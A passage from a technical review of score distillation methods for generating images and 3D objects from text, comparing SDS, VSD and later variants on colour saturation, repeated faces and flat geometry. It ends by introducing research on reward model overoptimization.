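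Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had found a similar pattern with 1,000 COCO captions in *ProlificDreamer*, which introduced VSD. FID was 47.91 for ordinary sampling, 90.09 for SDS, 68.02 for VSD with four images optimized together, and 66.68 for VSD with eight. VSD closed only a little over half of the gap between SDS and ordinary sampling. Wang and colleagues had an interest in VSD doing well, but McAllister and colleagues ranked it first even though they were proposing a competitor.

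The COCO comparison varies the guidance scale as well as the objective. McAllister and colleagues used each method's customary scale, 100 for SDS and 7.5 for VSD and NFSD, so some of SDS's poor score could be due to its guidance scale.

### What each method subtracts

All of these methods start from the prediction with the caption and subtract something. Write ε_y for that prediction, ε_∅ for the prediction without a caption, and s = 1 + ω for the guidance scale. The updates, leaving out the weight w(t), are then:

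| Method | Update | What the last term is |
|---|---|---|
| SDS | s(ε_y − ε_∅) + ε_∅ − ε | the added noise |
| NFSD | s(ε_y − ε_∅) + ε_∅ − ε_neg | the prediction for a general negative prompt |
| CSD | w₁(ε_y − ε_∅) + w₂(ε_∅ − ε_neg) | a negative prompt, which fades out |
| VSD | s(ε_y − ε_∅) + ε_∅ − ε_fit | the prediction of a model fitted to the current images |
| McAllister and colleagues | w(ε_y − ε_flaws) | the prediction for the caption plus a list of flaws |

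In SDS with s = 100, the guidance difference ε_y − ε_∅ is much larger than the other terms. McAllister and colleagues got very similar results at high guidance whether or not they kept those terms. SDS therefore effectively subtracts the unconditioned prediction. CSD does the same once w₂ reaches zero, which happened within the first 500 steps in this comparison. That probably explains why the two methods scored within four FID points of each other.

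NFSD's negative prompt contains phrases such as "unrealistic, blurry, low quality". NFSD leaves out the negative-prompt term at the lowest noise levels. McAllister and colleagues print this condition in reverse, and if their code had the same error, NFSD's score in the table is unfair. They argue that NFSD resembles SDS because the guidance difference still makes up most of the update at s = 7.5, and because the negative prompt doesn't mention the picture's content.

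VSD needs a second network, which Wang and colleagues usually made by adding a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA) to a copy of the frozen model. After each update to the images, the second network trains for one step to predict the noise in noised copies of them. This extra training is why VSD took 16 minutes per image.

McAllister and colleagues replaced the second network with words. They appended a fixed list of flaws, beginning "oversaturated, smooth, pixelated, cartoon", to the caption and subtracted the prediction for the longer text. By Bayes' rule,

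log[ p(z_t | y) / p(z_t | y, flaws) ] = −log p(flaws | z_t, y) + constant

so the update makes the picture less recognizable as a flawed one. It contains no extra reward for matching the caption, because the caption appears on both sides of the subtraction. This may be why the method needs SDS to set out the content first, for 500 of the 2,500 steps in the COCO comparison. When the team left that stage out in 3D, they got poor geometry and details that the prompt didn't mention.

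### Varying the guidance weight

Several groups varied the guidance, which helps show whether SDS would have done better at a lower setting. Papers differ on whether they quote ω or 1 + ω, but this hardly matters here. Wang and colleagues ran SDS on flat images at 7.5 and 100, and it failed at both, while VSD and ordinary sampling gave realistic pictures at 7.5. In *Adversarial Score Distillation*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2023) likewise got oversmoothed images from SDS at 7.5 and oversaturated ones at 100. Their SDS results at 10,000 resembled those from the guidance difference alone.

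*VividDreamer* (Zhuo, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tried a range of weights on the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse". As the weight rose, the horse gained texture and the astronaut gained detail, but the colours became steadily more saturated. Lowering the weight would therefore have reduced the saturation but lost texture and detail. The evidence for this is pictures from a handful of prompts, though the groups agree, and two of them used different code.

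Alldieck, Kolotouros and Sminchisescu (2024), in *Score Distillation Sampling with Learned Manifold Corrective*, saw the same trade-off with a different critic, a Google model that works directly on pixels at 128 × 128. Starting from a plain grey image, SDS produced blurry, washed-out pictures at low guidance. High guidance added detail but also oversaturated a chimpanzee's face and gave a mouse a second tail.

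The extra tail shows that parts can be repeated even without a 3D object, though the set-up may have encouraged this. To reach 512 × 512 pixels, Alldieck and colleagues showed the model the whole image for the first 150 steps and random patches afterwards. A patch with one tail may look fine even if the image has another tail elsewhere. They lowered the learning rate during the patch stage to limit invented detail.

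They also ran the sweep with DreamFusion's 3D pipeline. Low guidance produced little geometry, and none for a motorcycle. Higher guidance made the colours of a chair, a motorcycle and a ship more saturated, and gave an eagle a third wing and an extra claw.

Zhuo and colleagues used the two parts of SDS separately, starting some runs from random noise and others from a good picture that Stable Diffusion had generated. The guidance difference, ε_y − ε_∅, produced pictures that matched the prompt but were badly oversaturated and distorted, and it spoiled the good picture too. The remaining part, ε_y − ε, couldn't produce a picture from noise and turned the good one into nearly meaningless noise.

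Starting from the model's own sample is a useful test because the critic is almost certainly familiar with such an image. Both parts of SDS still moved the image away from that sample. This agrees with the theoretical result that SDS changes a set of images even when it is already correct. However, the theory predicts a bland picture, and the result was noisy. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so averaging there may not look like ordinary blur after decoding, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

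### Disagreement about the cause

Researchers agree that SDS produces oversaturated results at high guidance, but they disagree about why it needs high guidance. Each explanation leads to a different fix.

Alldieck and colleagues blame the gradient that should pull the picture towards natural images, ε_∅ − ε. If x̂ is the model's one-step estimate of the clean picture, then

ε_∅ − ε = (α_t/σ_t)(x − x̂)

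so the update moves x towards x̂. At high noise levels x̂ is blurry, which means that the update removes real detail even from a photograph. On this account DreamFusion needed strong guidance to drown out a harmful term. Alldieck and colleagues call the gradients noisy, but the blur is a systematic error, and averaging over more noise draws would not remove it. A perfect denoiser would blur too.

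Their fix, LMC-SDS, adds a small network that learns to predict how a clean picture would look after the diffusion model had noised and denoised it at a given noise level. The update then compares x̂ with this blurred prediction instead of with x, so the blur in both cancels out. An early version underestimated the contrast of the denoised pictures. The resulting difference pushed the optimization toward oversaturated, high-contrast images, which Alldieck and colleagues corrected by making the small network insensitive to overall brightness and contrast.

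LMC-SDS gave detailed flat images at a guidance scale of 8. Alldieck and colleagues also used it to train a network that turns photographs of cats into other animals. CLIP matched 59.2% of that network's results to the right caption, compared with 35.5% for SDS at the same guidance scale and 48.2% for SDS at a scale of 100. In a separate editing test, they reused one noise draw in the guidance term throughout each run instead of drawing fresh noise at every step. This raised the average perceptual distance between runs from 0.041 to 0.158, so some of the similarity between results seems to come from averaging over many noise draws.

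McAllister and colleagues give a different diagnosis, based on a Schrödinger bridge, which is roughly the most direct random process for turning one distribution of images into another. Here the source distribution is the current, flawed images, and the target is good images that fit the caption. The ideal update would run a deterministic sampler backwards from the current image to noise, using a description of the source, then forwards to a new image, using the caption. The difference between the new image and the current one is the direction in which to change the current image.

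Score distillation replaces this path with a single step, ε_target − ε_source. McAllister and colleagues point out that one step only approximates a curved path and that the source estimate may be wrong. At high guidance, SDS uses ε_∅ as the source estimate, which treats an oversaturated rendering as a typical training image.

They tested both errors by combining each source estimate with the full path. FID fell from 86.02 to 63.31 with the source estimate from SDS, from 67.89 to 60.07 with the description of flaws, and from 59.22 to 55.65 with the fitted model. The full path helped most where the source estimate was worst, so the two errors seem to overlap. The improvement is unsurprising, since the second half of the path is ordinary sampling from the critic. The full path needed a conventional one-step stage first, and in 3D it tended to add artifacts and make the optimization less stable.

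Another of their experiments fits the diagnosis less well. They asked GPT-4 for five alternative lists of flaws and saw no obvious difference in the results. Some of these lists contained phrases like "low contrast", "washed out" and "dull tones", which are close to the opposite of oversaturated. If the method worked by describing the current image accurately, these lists should have done worse. A general push away from bad pictures would explain the result better, although the result rests on visual comparison of a few examples.

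Wei and colleagues compare SDS to a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. As the generator changes, the discriminator learns to spot its remaining faults. Wei and colleagues build a discriminator out of the diffusion model,

D(z_t) = log[ p(y | z_t) / p(φ | z_t) ]

where φ is a learned prompt that stands for fake pictures. Training a generator against a version of D that gives extra weight to the caption leads to the update s(ε_y − ε_∅) + ε_∅ − ε_φ. This has the same form as VSD. SDS has the added noise in place of ε_φ, so its discriminator never learns anything about the pictures it is judging.

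VSD does train its second model, but only to predict noise. Wei and colleagues' method, adversarial score distillation (ASD), adds a term. It minimizes

‖ε_φ − ε‖² + γ ‖ε_y − ε_φ‖²

on the current images, with γ = −1 in the flat-image experiments. The negative sign pushes the prediction for fakes away from the prediction for the caption, which sharpens the discriminator. In their examples, VSD kept changing the main subject and layout during optimization, while ASD mostly kept them and adjusted colour and detail. ASD also restored natural colours to images that started out oversaturated. For flat images the evidence is again pictures. In a user study of 3D objects, 65.5% of responses preferred ASD to VSD for overall quality.

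One of Wei and colleagues' experiments bears on all of these accounts. They updated VSD's second model 50 times per step, so that it fitted the current images more closely, and the results became smooth, like those of SDS. They attribute this to a known problem with GANs of this type, but there is a simpler possible reason. If VSD is optimizing a single image x, the exact noise prediction for noised copies of it is

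(z_t − α_t x)/σ_t = ε

A perfectly fitted second model would therefore always predict the added noise, and VSD would reduce to SDS. VSD's advantage on a single image depends on the second model fitting imperfectly. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that this model generalizes beyond the exact images it has trained on.

This counts against the simplest version of the source-mismatch account, in which a more accurate estimate of the current image is always better. The account could still be right if "source" means a wider class of similarly flawed pictures, but the bridge theory doesn't determine how wide that class should be. Wu and colleagues found that a larger, more capable fitted model did help when they distilled a whole generator, possibly because a generator's outputs, unlike a single image, already form a broad distribution.

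Adding LMC-SDS and ASD to the COCO comparison at matched guidance would test the explanations directly against each other, but none of these papers does this. Under all three explanations, subtracting raw noise is a mistake, and VSD's success is compatible with each of them.

### Newer changes to the source and the divergence

Zhuo and colleagues replace ε_y − ε with the difference between the model's predictions at two nearby noise levels. They report that this allows a guidance weight of 7.5 in 3D.

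Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDS*, start from the bridge account and object that a fixed source description can't keep up with an object that changes at every step. They give the diffusion model the current rendering I as an additional input, through an existing add-on that lets it accept images, and use the update

ε_φ(z_t; y, t) − ε_φ(z_t; ∅, I, t)

To check the source estimate, they reconstruct the rendering from the second prediction. They either discard updates where the reconstruction is poor or fine-tune the add-on to make the reconstruction better. They report higher quality than earlier methods on T3Bench, a set of test prompts for 3D generation.

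The algebra from VSD also applies here. If the reconstruction were perfect, the second prediction would equal the added noise and the update would be ε_y − ε, which is SDS without guidance. That produced nothing recognizable in Zhuo and colleagues' test. So the image input must help by being somewhat inexact, and the reconstruction error can't fully measure the quality of the update.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dive3D*, blame the KL divergence for the lack of variety. They replace it with a divergence that compares scores directly,

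D = ∫ w(t) E[ d( s_p(z_t) − s_q(z_t) ) ] dt

where s_p is the score of the target, s_q the score of the current images, and d a distance function. This resembles the change that Luo and colleagues made for one-step generators. In the flat-image experiment, "a realistic Japanese building" under the KL objective kept coming out as a red and blue tower among green trees on a sunny day. The new objective also gave night scenes, snow, pavilions and houses. A prompt for a game character showed a similar increase in variety.

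Changing the divergence can't be enough by itself if there is only one image and its score is known exactly. In that case s_q = −(z_t − α_t x)/σ_t². If d is the squared distance and the distribution of z_t is held fixed while taking the gradient, the gradient with respect to x is

(2α_t/σ_t³)(ε_y − ε)

for each noise level, apart from w(t). This is the SDS update without guidance, with a different weight on each noise level. If the distribution of z_t moves with x as well, the objective becomes a reweighted version of the diffusion training loss, whose full gradient had already given DreamFusion unrealistic images. The extra variety in *Dive3D* must therefore depend on something else, most likely the separate network that approximates s_q.

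On GPTEval3D, a benchmark of 110 prompts in which a vision-language model compares 3D objects, *Dive3D* received an overall rating of 1243.3. DreamReward, which adds a reward model to SDS, received 1193.3, and ProlificDreamer received 1012.5, with DreamFusion fixed at 1000. But *Dive3D* also optimizes PickScore, a model of human preferences for images, and some of its experiments use a multi-view diffusion model. Its rating therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, which the flat-image comparison tries to do.

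### Limits of FID and of flat images

None of the methods in the COCO comparison optimizes FID, so it is a reasonably independent measure. But FID is also learned, and its results depend on the network that supplies the features. SDS beats CSD by about four points on ordinary FID, while CSD is slightly ahead on CLIP FID. The large gaps between ordinary sampling, VSD and SDS appear in both versions and are much more reliable than the order of the bottom three.

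FID is also a poor measure of variety for a single caption. McAllister and colleagues generated one picture for each of 5,000 captions, so a method that produced the same picture every time it was given a caption about a horse could still score well if its pictures for other captions were different. The reference pictures are photographs, so a cartoon style worsens the score even when the caption allows one.

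The COCO comparison also can't show whether the methods overoptimize, because it measures each one only after a fixed number of steps. Alldieck and colleagues noticed that each objective's faults became more pronounced with longer optimization, as we would expect from overoptimization. Plotting FID against the number of steps, alongside the objective's own value, would show whether quality peaks and then declines, and when.

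Improvements on flat images also carry over only partly to 3D. Wang and colleagues computed FID between renderings of 100 objects and ordinary samples for the same prompts. VSD lowered it from 118.92 to 107.02, or 10%, compared with about 25% on flat images. The reference images differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

A more fundamental limit of these experiments is that a flat image has no hidden sides. Unless researchers use patches, the critic receives the whole image at each step, and no second view can contradict the first. The experiments can therefore explain saturated colours and missing detail, but not why a 3D dog has several faces, which is known as the Janus problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VSD, the best of the optimization methods on COCO, still has this problem in 3D.

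## Failures observed in 3D objects: repeated faces and flat geometry

Because the critic receives only one rendering of a 3D object at a time, optimization can leave uncorrected both views that look right separately but contradict each other and wrong shapes beneath a convincing surface. DreamFusion's own evaluation contains examples of both faults.

### Scores with and without colour

Poole and colleagues compared DreamFusion with older methods that optimize a 3D object against CLIP, a model that matches images to text. One of these was Dream Fields, which they reimplemented with DreamFusion's 3D representation. They generated objects for 153 captions and measured R-Precision, which is how often CLIP picks the right caption for a rendering from a list that includes wrong ones. They used three versions of CLIP for scoring, including the one used as the critic for the Dream Fields objects.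 They also scored untextured renderings, which show the shaded shape in white.

| Objects and renderings | CLIP version used as critic | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields, colour | 99.9% | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Dream Fields, untextured | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| DreamFusion, colour | 77.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| DreamFusion, untextured | 46.6% | 42.5% | 58.5% |

DreamFusion optimized against a diffusion model, so none of the three versions of CLIP was its critic. The real photographs belonging to the captions scored only 77.1% and 79.1% on the two versions with results, so the 99.9% for Dream Fields can't mean that its renderings are nearly perfect. Its score drops by 17 to 21 points when another version of CLIP is used, which is a fair estimate of how far the optimization had exploited peculiarities of one network.

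However, the Dream Fields colour renderings still scored slightly higher than DreamFusion's with the other two versions, even though CLIP could hardly match any of the untextured shapes to their captions. The versions were trained on similar data and probably share many weaknesses. Removing the colour exposed a much larger fault than replacing the evaluator did. A gold evaluator, meaning a more trusted model kept out of training, may therefore miss the same faults as the critic if it receives the same input.

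Dream Fields didn't use untextured renderings during optimization, so its objective didn't reward shapes that were recognizable without colour. Its 1% score on untextured renderings therefore doesn't show that optimization ruined the geometry. DreamFusion did optimize with untextured renderings, which gives it an advantage on this test, but its untextured scores are still 21 to 33 points below its colour scores.

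### DreamFusion's ablation

Poole and colleagues also started from a stripped-down system and added its components back one at a time. At each stage they scored three kinds of rendering: plain surface colour, the lit object, and the untextured shape. The stripped-down system got the best score on plain colour, but it also gave the bulldog several heads and flat geometry. Anyone choosing between versions by that score would have picked the worst one.

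Adding "side view" and "back view" to the prompts improved the geometry but left rough surfaces, which looked poor under lighting. Rendering with a movable light during optimization improved the shape further, because a painted shadow looks identical to a real one in a single picture but doesn't move with the light. Untextured renderings then kept painted detail from passing as shape, since a flat board with a dog painted on it appears blank without its texture.

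Together the additions raised the score for lit renderings by 12.5 points. The last addition, untextured renderings, required the shape to match the caption without help from colour, and as a side effect the optimizer carved the pirate hat's skull and crossbones into the surface. This is a small example of the general problem that when a new check removes one false solution, the optimizer finds another way to satisfy the check.

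### Why judging one view at a time permits extra faces

An example with invented numbers shows how a critic can score a dog with too many faces above a normal one. Suppose every picture shows a dog from the front, the side or the back, and the critic gives these views probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 because people mostly photograph dogs from the front. Cameras spread evenly around a real dog would capture the front in a quarter of the views, a side in half and the back in a quarter. A defective dog shows a front to every camera, so the critic gives every view a probability of 0.6.

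For a single object, SDS maximizes the likelihood of each view separately, as derived earlier. The average log-likelihood over all cameras is

all fronts: ln 0.6 = −0.51

real dog: 0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.3 + 0.25 ln 0.1 = −1.31

so the defective dog wins, because every one of its views is the most probable kind of picture.

An objective could instead pool the views. Let q be the share of cameras that see each kind of view and p the critic's probabilities. The reverse KL divergence between them is

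KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

This is 0.51 for the all-front dog and 0.27 for the real one, so the real dog now scores better. The difference comes from the entropy of q, which is zero when all views are alike and 1.04 for the real dog.

Pooling isn't enough if the critic's bias is strong. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the divergence is 0.11 for the all-front dog and 1.23 for the real one. Removing the bias isn't enough either if the objective scores each view separately. If the critic gave each view a probability of one third, the two dogs would score the same.

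| Critic's probabilities (front, side, back) | Average log-likelihood: all fronts / real dog | Pooled KL: all fronts / real dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.51 / −1.31 | 0.51 / 0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.11 / −2.27 | 0.11 / 1.23 |
| one third each | −1.10 / −1.10 | 1.10 / 0.06 |

Higher log-likelihood and lower KL are better. The real dog scores clearly best only in the last row, where the objective pools the views and the critic has no bias.

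Even then, the pooled objective doesn't depend on which camera produces which view. A dog with its back and left side swapped would have the same q as a real one. The example also omits the view phrases in the prompt. If "back view" reliably steered the critic toward a back, each camera would have its own target, and judging views separately would work well.

### The case for biased training images

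In *RecDreamer*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether view phrases work this way. They prompted a diffusion model for front, side and back views of bears, cameras and kangaroos, and sorted the pictures by pose. Most of the pictures showed the front, including many whose prompts had asked for a side or back view. SDS with such a critic would push the back of a bear towards looking like a front.

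Two earlier methods try to make the view phrases more effective. Hong, Ahn and Kim's Debiased-SDS (2023) removes words from the prompt that conflict with the requested view and limits the size of the critic's corrections. Armandpour and colleagues' Perp-Neg (2023) uses negative prompts for the unwanted views. It subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's direction that is perpendicular to the main prompt's, so that pushing away from "front view" doesn't also push away from "dog".

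Independent tests of Debiased-SDS and Perp-Neg have been disappointing. Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D*, counted extra faces and body parts by hand on 100 prompts. Perp-Neg lowered DreamFusion's rate from 69% to 64%, which could be chance. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, more than 25 experts ranked seven methods on geometric consistency, and both ranked below plain SDS. These results are only weak evidence against the bias diagnosis, because adjusting the words "back view" can't achieve much if they often have no effect on the critic.

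RecDreamer changes the critic's distribution itself. It multiplies the density of each picture x by a correction that depends on its pose v:

p̃(x) = p(x) Σ_v [ f(v) / p(v) ] p(v | x)

Here p(v) is how often the critic's pictures show pose v, f(v) is the target frequency for that pose, and p(v | x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that picture x shows it. With the probabilities from the dog example and a target of one third for each pose, fronts get a weight of 0.56 and backs a weight of 3.33. The classifier needs no training. It compares the picture with templates the user supplies, one for each pose.

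The experts gave RecDreamer the best average score, 4.80, against 3.27 for VSD in second place. Zheng and colleagues also used classifiers to score how varied the poses were across ten views of each object. With their own pose classifier, RecDreamer scored 1.25 and the next best method, plain SDS, scored 1.15. With CLIP as the classifier, the lead shrank to 1.038 against 1.035. RecDreamer's optimization had used the first classifier as part of its objective, so the larger gain there is what we'd expect if it had partly overfitted to that classifier, as with Dream Fields and CLIP. The experts' ranking is better evidence, although it covers at most 22 prompts and the method's inventors ran the study.

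RecDreamer didn't eliminate the fault either. Zheng and colleagues generated a kangaroo and a bear repeatedly and scored each result, adding one point for each duplicated face or body and half a point for each duplicated leg, arm or tail. The kangaroos averaged 0.65 and the bears 0.94, with the worst bear scoring 2. The method takes about five hours per object, compared with three for VSD and 43 minutes for SDS.

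### The case for a missing entropy term

Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of SDS and VSD as likelihood maximization came up earlier, accept that the training images are biased but put the main fault in the objective. They add the entropy of the pooled views, with weight λ, and call the result entropic score distillation. Their objective is equivalent to minimizing a mixture of two divergences:

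λ KL(pooled views ‖ critic) + (1 − λ) KL(each view ‖ critic)

The change to VSD is small. VSD's second model receives the camera position along with the noised rendering. One object gives one picture per camera, so for each camera there is no spread to increase. If the second model doesn't receive the camera position, it has to describe the mixture of all views, and when most cameras see a face it comes to expect faces. Subtracting its prediction then pushes each view away from whatever the object already shows too often. Training only this version made the optimization unstable, so Wang and colleagues train the second model both with and without the camera position and subtract

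λ ε_fit(no camera) + (1 − λ) ε_fit(camera)

from the critic's prediction. Setting λ to 0 gives VSD back. For a statue of a dog reading a phone, λ = 1 removed the extra faces but lost realistic texture, and about 0.5 worked best.

One of their experiments separates the effect of the objective from that of the bias towards front views. They optimized a single large flat image for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse in space", but showed the critic only a random window of it at each step. SDS and VSD filled the picture with duplicate astronauts, while adding the entropy term left just one. A flat image has no camera angle or back view, so a shortage of back views in the training data can't explain the duplicates. They appeared because each window had to match the whole prompt. This requirement may also explain the mouse with two tails that Alldieck and colleagues got when they optimized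 in patches. Both results are single examples.

Wang and colleagues generated 3D objects from 120 prompts and had people judge the results. SDS succeeded on 18 prompts (15.0%), VSD on 23 (19.2%), and the method with the entropy term on 67 (55.8%). The gap between SDS and VSD could easily be due to chance, unlike the much larger gap between VSD and the entropy method.

The success rates also count objects with unrealistic colours or large floating fragments as failures, which lowers the rate for SDS in particular. A prompt counted as a success if any of three random seeds gave an acceptable object, so the rates for a single run are probably lower. If runs for the same prompt succeed independently and all prompts are equally hard, the single-run rates are about 5% for SDS, 7% for VSD and 24% for the entropy method. If all three seeds always succeed or fail together, the single-run rates equal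 the published ones. The actual rates are probably somewhere in between.

Zheng and colleagues did not find the same advantage. Their experts scored the entropy method at 3.21, practically level with VSD at 3.27. The order by FID, where lower is better, was reversed. Wang and colleagues measured 236 for their entropy method and 265 for VSD, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured 187 and 168. The second study was not an exact replication, since it used fewer prompts and ran VSD in Zheng and colleagues' own codebase but the entropy method in a public one. Zheng and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. Still, the result that most directly supports the entropy diagnosis comes from its proponents, and the one independent ranking does not support it.

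The dog example suggests one reason the benefit might be unreliable. Maximizing the average log-likelihood plus λ times the entropy gives q proportional to p^(1/λ). With λ = 1, the highest-scoring object shows fronts to 60% of cameras, the same share as in the critic's pictures. With λ = 0.5, it shows fronts to 78%. The real dog scores higher than the all-front dog only when λ is above 0.76, which is higher than the value that worked best in practice. Real prompts include view phrases, which presumably make up some of the difference, so the entropy term's benefit may depend on how well those phrases work for a given object.

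### How the two diagnoses meet

RecDreamer's experiments suggest that both diagnoses are partly right. In one test, Zheng and colleagues generated a batch of pictures before the optimization, measured how often each pose appeared, and used these fixed frequencies as p(v). This overcorrected a koala and undercorrected a zombie, though it should have worked well if the bias in the critic's pictures were the whole problem. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the poses that appear during score distillation differ from those in ordinary samples.

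In practice, RecDreamer estimates p(v) with a running average over the critic's recent estimates of the clean picture, which start from renderings of the current object. If the object shows too many fronts, the average for fronts rises and their weight falls. The correction for one view therefore depends on what the other views have recently shown, much as it does with the entropy term. So although RecDreamer's theory is about a biased critic, its implementation also supplies the missing connection between views.

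A group of objects can also be varied while each object lacks the variety it needs. When Zheng and colleagues optimized four 3D beagles together, one came to consist entirely of back views while others converged on different poses. The poses were balanced across the group, but each beagle was still defective. The researchers largely fixed this by making all four objects develop at the same pace. An entropy term on a population of outputs could fail in the same way if the variety that matters is within each output.

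### What the counts and scores measure

Fei and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running each method on 100 of DreamFusion's prompts, half about objects and half about animals. They counted an object as defective if it had several faces or a subtler error, such as a corgi with three ears. They also had people judge whether each object captured every aspect of its prompt, and computed FID against images from Stable Diffusion.

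| Method | Extra or missing parts | CLIP R-Precision | Good text match (people) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 69% | 54.6% | 63% | 116.6 |
| ProlificDreamer (VSD) | 78% | 74.8% | 72% | 83.9 |
| GSGEN | 66% | 76.0% | 64% | 104.5 |
| MVDream | 0% | 64.4% | 73% | 81.0 |
| DreamGaussian | 87% | 31.0% | 15% | 192.0 |
| DreamGaussian with MVDream | 8% | 22.0% | 51% | 158.9 |

About two thirds or more of the objects made by ProlificDreamer and by GSGEN, which adds guidance from a model trained on 3D shapes, were defective, while none of MVDream's were. CLIP still scored both methods above MVDream. ProlificDreamer and MVDream had nearly the same FID, and even people judging how well the objects matched the text rated them almost equally. A dog with two faces still has everything described in the prompt, so people judging text match won't necessarily mark it down.

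Zheng and colleagues tested whether FID unfairly favours objects with fronts all round because its reference pictures, made by Stable Diffusion, are mostly front views. Balancing the poses in those pictures changed no method's FID by more than 1.5 points. FID seems to respond mainly to texture and colour, so extra faces with good texture barely worsen the score.

The rates depend on the mix of prompts, since animals have an obvious front and fail more often than objects. Wang and colleagues chose prompts whose subjects have a clear front, which makes the fault easier to study but exaggerates how common it is. With only 100 prompts, the nine-point difference between DreamFusion and ProlificDreamer may be noise. MVDream had no failures, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

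Fei and colleagues tried to replace the manual count with an automatic one. Their detector compared the first view of an object with views from all around it, using features from CLIP or DINOv2, another image network, and flagged similar views on the far side. Its best accuracy was around 50%. Without a reliable detector, the counts depend on the judgement of researchers who were also proposing their own method. Their judgement could easily account for a difference of a few points, but it doesn't matter much for the largest differences, such as 87% against 8%.

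### Guidance and faces

Lower guidance weights give more natural colours, as the flat-image experiments showed. Their effect on faces is harder to predict, because guidance strengthens the effect of everything in the prompt, including the view phrase. Suppose that "back view" raises the odds of a back over a front by only 10%, starting from the dog example's odds of one to six. With ω = 6.5, the critic's odds are still about three to one for a front, while with ω = 100 they are about 2,500 to one for a back. By this reasoning, lowering the guidance to repair the colours could bring back extra faces.

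But strong guidance could also have the opposite effect and put faces on the back of the dog as well, because guidance favors whatever makes the caption recognizable, and a face is one of the easiest ways to recognize a dog. Which effect dominates depends on how much the critic responds to the view phrase compared with the rest of the prompt.

The available counts don't show whether higher guidance causes more defects. In Fei and colleagues' count, ProlificDreamer, which normally uses a guidance scale of 7.5, had more defective objects than DreamFusion. But Wang and colleagues' success rates slightly favoured VSD at 7.5 over SDS at 100. The two methods also differ in much more than guidance. Alldieck and colleagues varied guidance alone in 3D, and the higher setting produced an eagle with a third wing, but that was one object.

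Lukoianov et al. (2024) show in *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* that good texture at low guidance doesn't require agreement between views. They interpret SDS as a noisy version of DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler. DDIM carries its noise estimate from one step to the next, while SDS draws new noise at every step. They replace this random noise with noise inferred from the current rendering and the prompt by running the sampler backwards for up to ten steps. This produced sharp, naturally coloured objects at a guidance scale of 7.5.

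The method improves each view but does not link the views to one another. Lukoianov and colleagues report that there is "little to no communication between opposite views", and that content can drift from one side to another. Their objects were also sometimes flat or hollow "billboards", even though the objective includes a term that favours convex shapes. Hollow shapes are especially hard to detect for a critic that evaluates single pictures, because a face pressed into a surface, like the inside of a mask, can look like an ordinary face that turns to follow the viewer.

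Automatic scores were again little help. On 43 prompts, a CLIP-based measure rated SDS renderings 99% "sharp" and 98% "real". The new method got 98% and 97%, although it was designed to correct the blurry, cartoon-like look of SDS.

### Critics that receive several views

MVDream addresses the problem most directly. Shi and colleagues trained it to denoise several views of the same object together, given the camera position for each, and the network lets features of one view influence the others. In score distillation, the critic then evaluates the joint probability of N views given the prompt and the cameras, p(x₁, …, x_N | y, c₁, …, c_N), so views showing a dog's front on opposite sides become an improbable combination.

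The best evidence that this works comes from DreamGaussian, where adding MVDream lowered the share of defective objects from 87% to 8%. The general approach stayed the same, so this is a closer comparison than one between separate methods, but it doesn't show which part of MVDream caused the improvement. The retraining provided exact camera positions, many more side and back views, and the ability to compare pictures, so it addressed biased training images and isolated views at the same time.

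According to Fei and colleagues, about 70% of MVDream's training data were renderings of synthetic 3D objects and only 30% were ordinary web images. They found that a Gaussian-based system with MVDream as its only critic produced objects with limited variety and realism. After 2,000 steps against MVDream, they ran 1,000 more against MVDream and ordinary Stable Diffusion together. FID improved from 94.2 to 79.5 and CLIP R-Precision rose from 57% to 74%, but the share of defective objects also rose, from 1% to 6%. MVDream's limitation is less clear when comparing across systems, since its own NeRF-based system had one of the best FIDs in their table.

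Extra optimization alone doesn't seem to explain the better texture. When Fei and colleagues ran the additional 1,000 steps with only MVDream, realism didn't improve. With only Stable Diffusion, the objects became more realistic but drifted away from their original colours and textures. The realism therefore came from Stable Diffusion, the critic that had trained on real pictures but couldn't compare views.

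They then stopped the joint refinement after 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. At 300 steps the objects had a single face but were slightly blurry. With more steps, the texture became sharper and extra faces appeared. This resembles overoptimization more closely than a comparison of finished objects does, because the prompts and critics stay the same and only the amount of optimization changes. It isn't a pure case, since the texture improves while the extra faces appear.

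Fei and colleagues judged the trend by eye on six animal prompts: a chimpanzee, a corgi, a squirrel, a pig, a koala and a capybara. Their full system also produced six defective objects in 100 prompts. If these are the same six, the experiment shows when the fault appeared in objects that were going to fail, while the other 94 went through 1,000 steps without it.

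## Measurements of overoptimization in reinforcement learning from reward models

Fei and colleagues saw extra faces appear as refinement went on, but they judged the trend by eye and had no curve of quality against the amount of optimization. Research on reward models has produced many such curves, though differences between the two settings affect how far they apply to 3D.

| | Score distillation | Reinforcement learning from a reward model |
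|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer changes | Usually one 3D object | A policy, which can produce many outputs |
| What the critic returns | A direction in which to change each picture | One number per output |
| Do gradients pass through the critic? | No, SDS leaves that derivative out | Usually not, since the scores are enough |
| What the critic trained on | Captioned pictures | People's choices between pairs of outputs |
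| Can anyone sample from the critic? | Yes | No |

### A model in place of human judges

Plotting true quality against optimization takes a very large number of quality judgements, and paying people for them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold evaluator, and treated its scores as the truth. They compared pairs of replies to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Each small model served as the critic for a language model, and the gold evaluator scored the results.

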